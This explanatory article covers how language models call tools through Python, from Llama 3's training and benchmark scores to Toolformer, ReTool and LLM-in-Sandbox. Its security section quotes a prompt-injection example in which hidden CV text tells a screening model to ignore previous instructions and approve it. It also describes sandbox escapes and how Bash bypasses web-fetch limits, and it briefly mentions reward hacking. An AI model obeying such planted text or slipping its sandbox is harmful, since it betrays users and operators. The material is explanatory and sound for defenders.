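# Language models that call tools through a Python interpreter

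## How a language model calls a tool through Python

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot check today's weather, open a file or send an email on its own, but it can write text that asks for a tool, which is a function or service outside the model. This text, known as a tool call, names the tool and gives its arguments, the values to pass to it. Another program, the executor, finds the call in the model's output, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers call this process tool use or function calling.

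In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) sort tools by what they do. Some bring in information, such as the current time, some change something in the world, such as a post on a website, and some only compute. Many do more than one of these. Wang and colleagues see little use for tools in translation or summarization, where the tool would usually be another neural network, often a weaker one than the model calling it.

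Developers often write a language model's tools as Python functions. In many systems, the model also calls a tool by writing Python code, which an interpreter runs like any other code.

### The loop

Along with the user's question, the developer's application sends the model a definition of each tool, giving its name, what it does and what arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, these definitions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions ahead of the conversation, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained the model on. They therefore take up room in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. OpenAI bills for the definitions as input and suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* reports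 that any request offering a tool to Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, also includes at least 286 tokens of instructions besides the definitions.

The model then writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call. If it writes a call, it stops there, and a marker in the output lets the application detect the call. The tool has not run yet, because "a model cannot actually call the tool itself" (*Tool use*, in Hugging Face's documentation for Transformers, a widely used library for running open models).

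Next the executor reads the name and arguments from the text, runs the matching function and sends back the output. In OpenAI's basic pattern, the application makes a second request containing the tool definitions, the original question, the call and the output, so they are all in the context window. The model may then answer the user or write another call, in which case the application repeats these steps. A single response can contain several calls.

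The executor often runs in the developer's own application, but it can also run elsewhere. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers, where the model may search several times before the developer's application gets a response. Wherever the executor runs, the model never receives the code inside a tool that the developer has defined, and works from the tool's definition and the text it returns.

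### One tool in four notations

A small example makes this concrete. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the documentation for a family of models that Meta released in 2024, includes a weather tool with the name `get_current_conditions`. Meta gives it only in JSON, a plain-text data format of names and values. As a Python function the same tool would look like this:

```python
def get_current_conditions(location: str, unit: str) -> str:
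    """
    Get current weather conditions for one location.

    Args:
        location: City and state, such as "San Francisco, CA".
        unit: Temperature unit to use. Infer it from where the
            user is. (choices: ["Celsius", "Fahrenheit"])
    """
    ...
```

The first line is the function signature, which gives the function's name, its parameters and their declared types. The text between the triple quotation marks is the docstring, which describes what the function does and how to use it. The three dots stand for the body, the code that would contact a weather service.

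A JSON schema carries the same information in a form that does not depend on Python. Here it is with Meta's descriptions shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_conditions",
  "description": "Current weather for one location",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location", "unit"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "description": "City and state, such as San Francisco, CA",
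        "type": "string"
      },
      "unit": {
        "description": "Infer this from where the user is",
        "enum": ["Celsius", "Fahrenheit"],
        "type": "string"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The Transformers library builds the schema from the Python function's name, arguments, argument types and docstring, so developers don't have to write the schema separately. It ignores the function's body. Developers can add a description of what the function returns, but Hugging Face notes that most models will not use it.

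The call, too, has two forms. In Python:

```python
get_current_conditions(location="San Francisco, CA", unit="Fahrenheit")
```

And as a JSON call, an object that holds the tool's name and its arguments:

```json
{"name": "get_current_conditions",
 "parameters": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "Fahrenheit"}}
```

In Meta's example, the user asks about the weather in "San Fransisco", misspelled and without a state or temperature unit. The model's call corrects the spelling, adds "CA" and selects Fahrenheit, which the model had to infer from the question and the tool's definition. The executor returns a short forecast with a high of 76° and a low of 56°, but the final answer reports those temperatures for Menlo Park. This error is probably left over from another example on the same page, which asks about Menlo Park. It still illustrates that a correct call does not guarantee a correct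 answer, because the model generates the final answer in the same way as any other text.

This was zero-shot tool use, in which a model calls a tool from its definition alone, with no example of its use and no training on that tool. Most of the tools that companies build for themselves are used this way. A model can also be trained on a tool's exact definition. Anthropic publishes several such tools, for jobs such as editing files, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably and recovers better from errors than with custom tools that do the same thing. For any other tool, the definition has to contain everything the model needs to call it correctly. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model receives.

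### How much the model may write

In the weather example, the model picks one function from a list and fills in its arguments, which is the most restrictive kind of arrangement. The executor compares the name in the call with the functions the developer has written and runs nothing if there is no match. Developers can restrict the model further by removing arguments. For example, OpenAI suggests that a refund tool need not take an order number from the model if the application already knows it. But a short list of tools can still allow many operations if one of them accepts very general input. The clearest case is SQL, the standard language for database queries. Wang and colleagues point out that a single SQL tool can read data, compute with it or change it, depending on the query.

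A wider arrangement lets the model write a program around the functions it has been given:

```python
for city in ["San Francisco, CA", "Fresno, CA", "San Diego, CA"]:
    report = get_current_conditions(location=city, unit="Fahrenheit")
    if "rain" in report.lower():
        print(city)
```

The model writes this once, the executor calls the weather function three times, and the model gets back only the names of rainy cities. This is called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that calls several tools and processes their results before the model sees them. The program can feed one tool's output into another or repeat a call until it succeeds, without the model writing each call separately. The program is supposed to interact with the outside world only through the functions it is given, and the executor has to enforce that limit. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*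 describes one way to do this in smolagents, a library for building agents (systems in which a model acts through tools over many steps). The library includes a restricted Python interpreter that accepts only the imports an agent's developer has listed, caps the number of operations and refuses anything not defined in advance. The library's developers concede that it is "not watertight". If an agent's developer permits a seemingly harmless image-processing package, a program could still fill the disk by saving thousands of images.

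The most permissive arrangement gives the model an ordinary Python interpreter and lets it run any code it writes. In a harmless example from Meta, the model is asked whether 7 is prime, and it writes a function that tests for primes and prints the result. The main appeal is that developers don't have to foresee each question and supply a tool for it. The same interpreter can also open files, contact other computers and start other programs, so the model can do whatever the surrounding machine lets the interpreter do.

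Restricting which tools a model can call by name does little to limit a model that can run arbitrary Python. Even without a web-search tool, it can reach the network through Python and its libraries. Anthropic gives the same warning about its coding agent, Claude Code, whose general-purpose tool is Bash, a command line, instead of a Python interpreter. A developer can limit the agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites, but as long as Bash is available, Claude can reach any address with ordinary download programs. Filtering the text of commands doesn't reliably block these programs either. Anthropic cautions that such a filter catches the form of a command that Claude usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program, because the same program can be started in other ways.

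Confining the code while it runs does help, whatever the code looks like. A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the code gets only the system resources it is authorized to use. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits, so they apply to every program that a command starts. According to Anthropic, code in this sandbox can by default write only inside the current working folder but can read nearly the whole computer. Sandboxed code might therefore be unable to damage a private file but still able to read it, so the separate limits on network access matter a great deal.

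Sandboxes also have bugs, and some let a program confined to a few given functions run arbitrary Python. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, records that attackers could escape the restricted interpreter in version 1.14.0 of smolagents and run their own code on the host machine.

### What can go wrong

A tool call can be wrong even when nobody intends harm. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Anthropic warns that Claude, particularly its Sonnet models, may fill in "New York, NY" instead of asking. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a strict mode that forces calls to match the schema, but it would not catch this error because "New York, NY" is a valid location. A wrong guess in a weather lookup only produces a useless answer, but it could do much more damage in a tool that issues refunds or deletes records.

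A second danger is that a user deliberately asks for something harmful. Damage can then happen even when the model and executor both work as designed. Interpreter abuse is a request of this kind that aims to get the model to write and run harmful code in its attached interpreter. The model can refuse a harmful request, and a sandbox can limit the damage if it doesn't.

Finally, the harm may come from code or data that the model encounters, rather than from the user or the model itself. For example, a folder that the model has opened may contain scripts that could run automatically, so Claude Code asks for approval before certain commands in a new folder. Data can contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or a tool result, that the model may follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December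 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

The attack works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers solved a similar problem in databases by passing data separately from commands, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, because they have no such separation to enforce. Detection and training can make attacks less likely to succeed, but developers should plan for some getting through. In the worst case, according to David C, a successful attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.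 That is not much if the only tool is `get_current_conditions`, but an unrestricted interpreter would expose everything it can reach.

### Before 2024

These designs build on two lines of work from late 2022. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the resulting observation. The model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish. This beat reasoning without tools at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that combine several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a hand-checked sample from the second task, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's, though ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes kept repeating the same step. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language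 Models* (2024) later disputed why the method works. It attributed performance in a text game of household tasks to close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, not to the interleaved thoughts. That finding does not affect the Wikipedia results. In *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model turn a word problem into a Python program and left the arithmetic to the interpreter. On school-level problems, the same model scored 72.0% with this method and 65.6% when reasoning step by step in prose. With much larger numbers in the questions, the scores were 61.2% and 23.1%. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported an average gain of about 12% from a very similar method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. These methods relied mainly on worked examples in the prompt, whereas Toolformer and then Gorilla built tool use into the model's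 training. Gorilla's training covered 1,645 programming interfaces, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

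## Llama 3: tools as Python functions, and the training to call them

Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024 in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, named for their billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper by Meta's Llama Team, describes how Meta trained them to use tools. It calls all three models Llama 3 for short. Meta's documentation gives the prompt format, the exact text that passes between the model and the executor.

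### The published design

Meta trained Llama 3 to use three tools, which the paper calls core tools. The model uses Brave Search, a web search engine, to look up recent events and other facts. It uses Wolfram Alpha for problems in mathematics and science, and a Python interpreter for complex calculations and work on files the user has uploaded. Because the model is already trained on these tools, a developer only has to switch them on in the system prompt, without using space in the context window for their definitions.

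Meta built the core tools as Python objects with methods, so a web search is a line of Python, `brave_search.call(query="...")`. Any other tool can be a plain Python function. Its developer may add examples, but according to the paper Llama 3 needs only the function signature and docstring to write a suitable call. Meta also converts definitions and calls to JSON, for example when the tool is a web service.

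In this design, one Python interpreter executes every tool call, and the developer has to enable it in the system prompt. This is simple, because a search and a fifty-line program are both Python, but it also ties search to code execution. Every core-tool example in the Llama 3.1 documentation includes the line `Environment: ipython`, which Meta notes is enough by itself to turn on the code interpreter. A developer who wanted only web search might get a program instead, and the executor would have to either run or reject it.

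Unlike the paper, the documentation presents new tools as JSON schemas and has the model reply with JSON calls, which an executor must translate before Python can run them. Meta's *Llama 3.3*, the documentation for a later 70B model, defines tools in JSON but has the model write its calls in Python syntax.

### One equation, from question to answer

Meta's documentation shows a full example of handling a user's request for help solving x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The system prompt contains the environment line, a second line naming Brave Search and Wolfram Alpha, the current date, and the model's knowledge cutoff date.

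The model's reply opens with the Python tag, a special token (a unit of text reserved for marking structure) that signals a tool call. Then comes the call itself:

```python
wolfram_alpha.call(query="solve x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0")
```

The reply ends with another special token, the end-of-message token, which means that Llama 3.1 has paused for a result and will continue once it has one. The executor needs to tell this token apart from the end-of-turn token, which means that the model has finished with the user's request.

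The executor sends the query to Wolfram Alpha, which returns a JSON object containing the solutions x = 4 and x = ±(i√6). The application then returns this result to the model with the rest of the conversation. Each message in a Llama conversation has a role. Besides the usual system, user and assistant roles, Llama 3.1 has one called ipython for the output of tools, which here labels the Wolfram Alpha result. The name comes from an interactive Python shell, but Meta explains that it means "tool".

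Once the result is in its context window, the model writes one sentence giving the three solutions and ends its turn. The answer is correct, since the left side of the equation factors into (x − 4)(x² + 6). The model's part was to choose the tool, write the query and copy out the result.

The stopping token does not always identify a tool call. If a developer defines a new tool in JSON and leaves out the environment line, Llama 3.1 ends its tool call with the end-of-turn token, as it would end an ordinary answer. An executor that waited only for the end-of-message token would miss the call, so executors also have to check the text.

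### Training with the core tools

Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training ran in several rounds, each combining fine-tuning on example conversations with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other.

Earlier versions of Llama 3 generated the first tool examples. To make a single-step example, Meta had the model write a question that would need a core tool, such as one about events after its knowledge cutoff. The model then wrote a tool call, guided by a few worked examples. Meta ran the call, added the output to the context and had the model write a final answer. The finished example contained all of these steps and a system prompt. Meta removed about 30% of this set because the call would not run or the format was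 wrong. This filter would miss a call that ran properly but searched for the wrong thing.

Meta created multi-step examples in a similar way, but with questions that needed at least two calls, to the same tool or to different ones. The solutions alternated between reasoning and tool calls, as in ReAct. Meta also created examples with uploaded files of twelve types, including spreadsheets, PDFs and Python code. Each asked the model to summarize the file, fix a bug, speed up code, or analyze or plot data.

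The generated data was mainly a starting point, so that human annotators would have less to correct. Meta relied on these annotators, whereas Toolformer, an earlier method, had largely done without them. They judged each message separately, because the model may write several messages to answer a user, and a rating of the whole answer would not show which message was wrong. At each step, an annotator compared two candidate messages and picked the better one, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. This produced separate feedback on the model's tool calls and on its reasoning about the tool outputs. Annotators could not rank or edit the tool outputs themselves.

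The annotation work became harder as the model improved. Annotators started with single questions, then moved to conversations, and finally to multi-step tasks and data analysis. Meta looked for difficult cases, including tasks with more than three steps and calls that did not return a satisfying answer.

Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. In this stage of its usual post-training, a model writes several replies to the same prompt and only the best goes into the training data.

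Llama 3 also had to learn when not to call a tool. Meta varied the system prompts in its generated data so that the model would use tools only when the prompt activated them. It also added examples in which tools were activated but the answers to easy arithmetic and trivia questions didn't use them. A model trained only on questions that need a tool could easily learn to search the web even for simple facts, such as the capital of France.

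Meta also used the interpreter when training Llama 3 in mathematics. It had the model solve problems in a mix of prose and Python, ran the code, and used the results to discard solutions with invalid reasoning.

### Training for tools the model has never seen

Zero-shot tool use needed different data. Each example contained function definitions, a user's query and the correct call. Inventing enough varied functions is difficult, so Meta took real ones from The Stack, a large collection of public source code. It extracted function calls and the definitions of the called functions, then removed unsuitable cases, such as functions that had no docstring or would not run. Llama 3 then wrote a natural-language query for each call.

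This method starts with a function call and has the model write a question that the call would answer. Given `convert_currency(amount=250, source="EUR", target="JPY")`, for example, the model might write "How many yen would I get for 250 euros?" The advantage is that both the function and the call come from working code. The drawback is that a question written from a finished call tends to contain every value the call needs, while real users leave things out, such as the city when they ask about the weather.

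Meta included nested and parallel calls as well as simple ones. In a nested call, one function call supplies an argument to another. Parallel calls form a list of calls that do not depend on each other. With the weather function from earlier and an invented function that looks up a user's home city, they would look like this:

```python
# Nested
get_current_conditions(location=get_home_city(user="Ana"), unit="Celsius")

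# Parallel
[get_current_conditions(location="Fresno, CA", unit="Celsius"),
 get_current_conditions(location="San Diego, CA", unit="Celsius")]
```

When one call is nested inside another, an executor has to run the inner one first, but it can run parallel calls in any order or all at once. The Llama 3.3 format is a list of parallel calls. In Meta's sample, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and Seattle, and the model returns two calls in one list. Nesting is harder to fit into the JSON format for Llama 3.1, in which the model is prompted to give a tool name and argument values and not to use variables.

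For longer conversations, Meta had several copies of Llama 3 play different roles and make up the subject areas, tools, user queries, calls and tool responses. These responses could include only the difficulties the model could generate, whereas for the core-tool data, Meta ran the calls and the model had to handle whatever the tool returned.

### The scores in 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports zero-shot scores on four benchmarks: Nexus, API-Bank, API-Bench (the test set that accompanied Gorilla) and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. These are the percentages of correct calls for Llama 3 and some of its rivals at the time, with 95% confidence intervals:

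| Model | Nexus | API-Bank | API-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 ± 4.1 | 82.6 ± 3.8 | 8.2 ± 1.3 | 76.1 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.7 ± 4.2 | 90.0 ± 3.0 | 29.7 ± 2.1 | 84.8 ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 58.7 ± 4.1 | 92.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.2 | 88.5 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 36.3 ± 2.2 | 85.9 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 50.3 ± 4.2 | 89.0 ± 3.1 | 22.5 ± 1.9 | 88.3 ± 1.5 |
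| GPT-4o | 56.1 ± 4.2 | 91.3 ± 2.8 | 41.4 ± 2.3 | 80.5 ± 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 ± 4.2 | 92.6 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.3 | 90.2 ± 1.4 |

Meta calculated each margin as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. The margins imply roughly 550 questions for Nexus and 1,700 for BFCL, which is why the Nexus margins are much wider. The formula covers only the random variation in which questions were included in the test. Meta acknowledges other sources of variation, so the true uncertainty is larger.

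Several of the differences are too small to mean much. The 405B model leads GPT-4o by 2.6 points on Nexus and trails Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.3 on API-Bank, both well within the margins of error. On API-Bench, though, Claude leads the 405B model by almost 25 points, and the paper's discussion of the results omits that benchmark. The rankings also change from one test to the next, so the four tests do not measure a single skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo beats GPT-4 on API-Bench and the newer GPT-4o on BFCL.

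To make the comparison fairer, Meta ran the rival models itself where it could and used the higher of its own score and the published one. It also removed benchmark prompts from its post-training data, but only exact matches, so reworded test questions could have remained.

Meta also had people compare the 405B model with GPT-4o on 2,000 prompts that called for running code. The prompts came from public chat logs, an existing benchmark, human writers and a model. Llama 3 did significantly better on text-only coding tasks and on drawing plots, but worse on tasks with uploaded files, although it had been trained on twelve file types. GPT-4o ran inside OpenAI's Assistants API, which has its own code interpreter, so the surrounding software may account for some of the difference.

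### BFCL and Meta's models in late 2026

BFCL is still in use, but the test has changed considerably. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the grader checks a call without running it, by parsing it into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the code, and checking the tree. Nobody has to build a working version of every tool, so the method can extend to thousands of functions. Some functions came from experts and others from users. The benchmark also tests whether a model avoids making a call when it should not, and whether it can act over many steps in a system that remembers earlier actions. In mid-2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, changing situations and long tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so this may no longer be true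 of the strongest ones.

The fourth version, BFCL v4, gives most of its weight to harder tasks. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, web search and memory tasks count for 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations for 30%. Ordinary single-turn calls count for 20%, half from the "live" set of user-contributed functions and half from the "non-live" set. The last 10% depends on recognizing when no available function fits. Llama 3's 88.5% therefore cannot be compared directly with a v4 overall score.

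Small models still score much lower in multi-turn conversations than on live or non-live calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that its base model scored 88.0% on non-live calls and 21.9% in multi-turn conversations. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model from IBM scored 76.5% on live calls and 23.0% in multi-turn conversations. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on the non-live questions and still fail the multi-turn ones.

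More training on tool calls does not necessarily close this gap. When the IBM model trained on four separate portions of the TOUMAII data, its live score rose by about 1 point each time, while its multi-turn score fell by 1 to 2.5 points. Data quality can matter far more. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuning on a raw set of examples lowered the model's score on non-live calls by 57 points. Training on a cleaned set left that score within 3.3 points of where it started and raised the multi-turn score to 26.6%.

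The public leaderboard may be out of date. LLM Reference's *Best LLMs for JSON / Tool use (2026)* (2026), a page in a model directory and not a strong source, reported in mid-November that the leaderboard had not changed since April. If so, it has no results for the models Meta released in the autumn.

Those models belong to a new family called Muse, which began in April 2026 with Muse Spark. Unlike earlier Meta models, Muse Spark was not available to download at launch (Fortune, 2026). In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable version with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Its context window holds a million tokens, about eight times as many as Llama 3's. Three days earlier, Meta had released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder*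 (2026) presents as models for personal and professional agents.

Meta, like BFCL, has moved toward testing whole pieces of work. Its product page *Muse Spark* includes results for Muse Spark 1.3 on JobBench (professional tool use), OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and GDPval-AA v2 (knowledge work). Neither these results nor those from BFCL v4 are comparable with Llama 3's 2024 scores. Some caution about Meta's own figures is also reasonable, because Fortune reports that Meta later admitted to boosting benchmark scores for Llama 4, the generation between Llama 3 and Muse, with specialized versions that it had not released.

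### Limits in Meta's own documentation

The smallest Llama 3 model had the best BFCL score among models of its size, but Meta warns that it "can not reliably maintain a conversation alongside tool calling definitions." It can make zero-shot calls, but developers should remove the tool instructions when the user only wants to talk. Meta recommends the 70B or 405B model for applications that combine conversation and tool calling. A benchmark that tests one call at a time would not detect this weakness.

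One user's report suggests that the 8B model could also fail after a correct call. In the Hugging Face post *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tool-use ability is not as good as expected*, sparklingjuly describes giving the model Meta's weather example, including the call and the returned forecast. The model replied that the output was simulated and might not reflect the actual weather in San Francisco, and it did not report the forecast. This is one report of one prompt, so it does not show how often the problem occurred.

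Another limit appears in one of Meta's sample calls. The tool returns the most popular songs on Spotify, and its definition declares the parameter `n`, the number of songs, as an integer. A user asks for the top five, and the model supplies these arguments:

```json
{"n": "5"}
```

The quotation marks make this text rather than a number. Python does not enforce a function's declared types when it runs, so the mistake may go unnoticed until it causes a problem. Some operations would stop with an error, but others would give a wrong result without one. For example, `"5" * 2` is `"55"`. Meta's example continues without an error and shows a list of five songs. In a similar example in the Llama 3.3 documentation, the model gets the type right and passes the user number 7890 without quotation marks.

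The executor therefore has to check each argument against its declared type, and convert or reject any that don't match, before it runs the function. The strict modes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer would prevent this error, because text in place of an integer violates the schema. A good benchmark score doesn't rule it out. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses a language model to grade BFCL's single-turn questions, and its grading instructions treat "5" and 5 as equivalent, so a model could get full marks there and still pass text to a function that needs a number.

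## Training on the results of tool calls: Toolformer, ReTool and LLM-in-Sandbox

Meta had human annotators judge Llama 3's tool calls one message at a time. This is expensive, and a call that looks useful to a person may not help the model. The alternative is to run the call and train the model according to the outcome. Toolformer (2023) checks whether the call's result makes the next words of a text easier to predict. Two later methods, ReTool and LLM-in-Sandbox, check whether the model reaches the right final answer.

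### Toolformer

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to turn ordinary web text into its own training data. GPT-J could call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few sample calls. GPT-J then picked the places in a passage where a call seemed most likely and wrote several candidate calls for each place, all of which an executor ran.

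Many of these calls were useless, so Toolformer filtered them by prediction loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a surprise. Toolformer takes a weighted average over the five tokens that follow the call, and the nearest token counts most. It keeps a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the loss when the model is given both the call and its result, and τ is a threshold set for each tool. L⁻ is the smaller of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result. Including the latter avoids crediting the tool for an improvement that comes from the question alone. For example, "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" already hints that a length is coming.

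One passage in the training data gives the Nile's length as "6,853 kilometers," and the question-answering tool returns "6,853 km". The probabilities below are invented, as is the division into tokens, but the weights are Toolformer's:

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| , | 4/15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
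| 853 | 3/15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| kilometers | 2/15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| , | 1/15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Weighted loss** | | 1.76 | 1.53 | 0.13 |

With natural logarithms, L⁻ is 1.53 and L⁺ is 0.13, so the call lowers the loss by 1.40. Toolformer would keep the call at a threshold of 1.0 but discard it at 2.0. The real call scored 2.08.

The filter correctly gave a low score of −0.02 to a calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, where the 23 was a percentage. But it gave 0.92 to a search for "Fast train success", even though the search returned a passage about a 1971 pop single. Schick and colleagues suspect that a little of this noise is useful, because it teaches the model not to follow every result blindly. The filter is also inefficient, since more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

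The researchers inserted the surviving calls and their results into the original text and finetuned GPT-J on it. On three sets of mathematical word problems, the resulting model, Toolformer, scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%, compared with 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% when they disabled its calls. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored between 10.0% and 19.8%. Toolformer could not pass one tool's result to another because its training data contained no such chains.

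Toolformer was fairly good at deciding when to call a tool. On one set of factual questions, it made a call 40.3% of the time under ordinary decoding. It got 44.3% right on the questions it answered without a call, against 34.9% on all questions with calls switched off, so it tended to make calls on the questions it was less likely to get right alone. For their main results, Schick and colleagues made calls much more likely by starting one whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. Using the top ten instead of the top three raised the share of questions with a call from 82.8% to 98.1%, but raised the score only from 52.9% to 53.5%. The researchers acknowledge that Toolformer does not take into account how much computation a call requires.

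### ReTool

Toolformer judges a call by the next five tokens, but a calculation in a long mathematical solution may only help pages later. Reinforcement learning can account for this delayed benefit. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, with a Python interpreter running during its reasoning.

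ReTool first finetuned the model to teach it the basics of using the interpreter. The researchers collected written solutions to mathematical problems, which human experts and another model checked. They then automatically rewrote the solutions to replace calculations done by hand with code and its output, and dropped any rewritten solution with a wrong final answer.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, a sandbox ran each block of code as soon as the model finished it and added the output, or any error message, to the solution. A rule then compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, with nothing extra for code that ran successfully. Feng and colleagues kept the reward this simple partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

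ReTool leaves the interpreter's output, which the model reads but does not write, out of the training loss. Otherwise training would adjust the model as if it had written the output itself, which could teach it to make up results. The reason Feng and colleagues give is that these outside tokens would interfere with the loss and make training less stable.

They tested the model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and averaged 32 runs:

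| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.7% | not reported |
| Initial finetuning only, with interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only reinforcement learning, 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| ReTool, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The comparison is reasonably fair because the text-only version was also finetuned first, on text. Access to an interpreter does not explain the gain by itself, since the finetuned model had one too and scored 26 points lower on the 2024 problems. The step counts, 400 against 1,080, are harder to interpret. They don't translate directly into a difference in computing, because training steps can take different amounts of it and ReTool's steps include running code.

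By the end of training, nearly 98% of the model's answers contained code. Its programs were almost five times as long as at the start, and they came earlier in the solution. Total answer length still fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because code replaced long written calculations. The model also began to repair its own programs, which Feng and colleagues had not explicitly trained it to do. In one case, its code used a function called `greedy` that it had not defined, and after reading the error message it wrote a version with the definition included.

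This kind of training now runs on a large scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system in which a single training or evaluation job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

### LLM-in-Sandbox

ReTool gave the model an interpreter for mathematics. LLM-in-Sandbox, from January 2026, gives it a whole computer and tests it on other subjects. The computer is a container, an isolated Linux system with its own files, a Python interpreter and common scientific libraries (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, 2026). The model has three tools: `bash` runs any command, `file_editor` views and changes files, and `finish` ends the task. It can also access the internet and install more software. It has up to 100 turns and leaves its answer in a file.

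The researchers gave seven models the same questions with and without the container, and with no extra training. The questions covered AIME 2025, university physics, chemistry, medicine, long documents of around 100,000 tokens, and instructions with precise constraints. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, when a model had the container:

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
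|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

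Cheng and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that strong models benefit consistently. Only Claude and DeepSeek improved in every subject, and some of those gains are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 and Kimi did worse in biomedicine, and MiniMax did much worse at following instructions. The six stronger models improved most clearly in mathematics and physics.

Some of the gains came from tasks that are awkward to do in prose. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a script that tried combinations and found 363 that fit. When long documents were stored as files, models could search them instead of reading everything, which cut Qwen3-Coder's token use from about 103,000 per question to 13,000. On most other kinds of task, the container increased token use.

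Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest model, mostly did worse with the container than without it. It took 23.7 turns on average, nearly twice as many as the others, but rarely used them to compute, work with files or fetch anything from outside the container, which the researchers describe as wandering.

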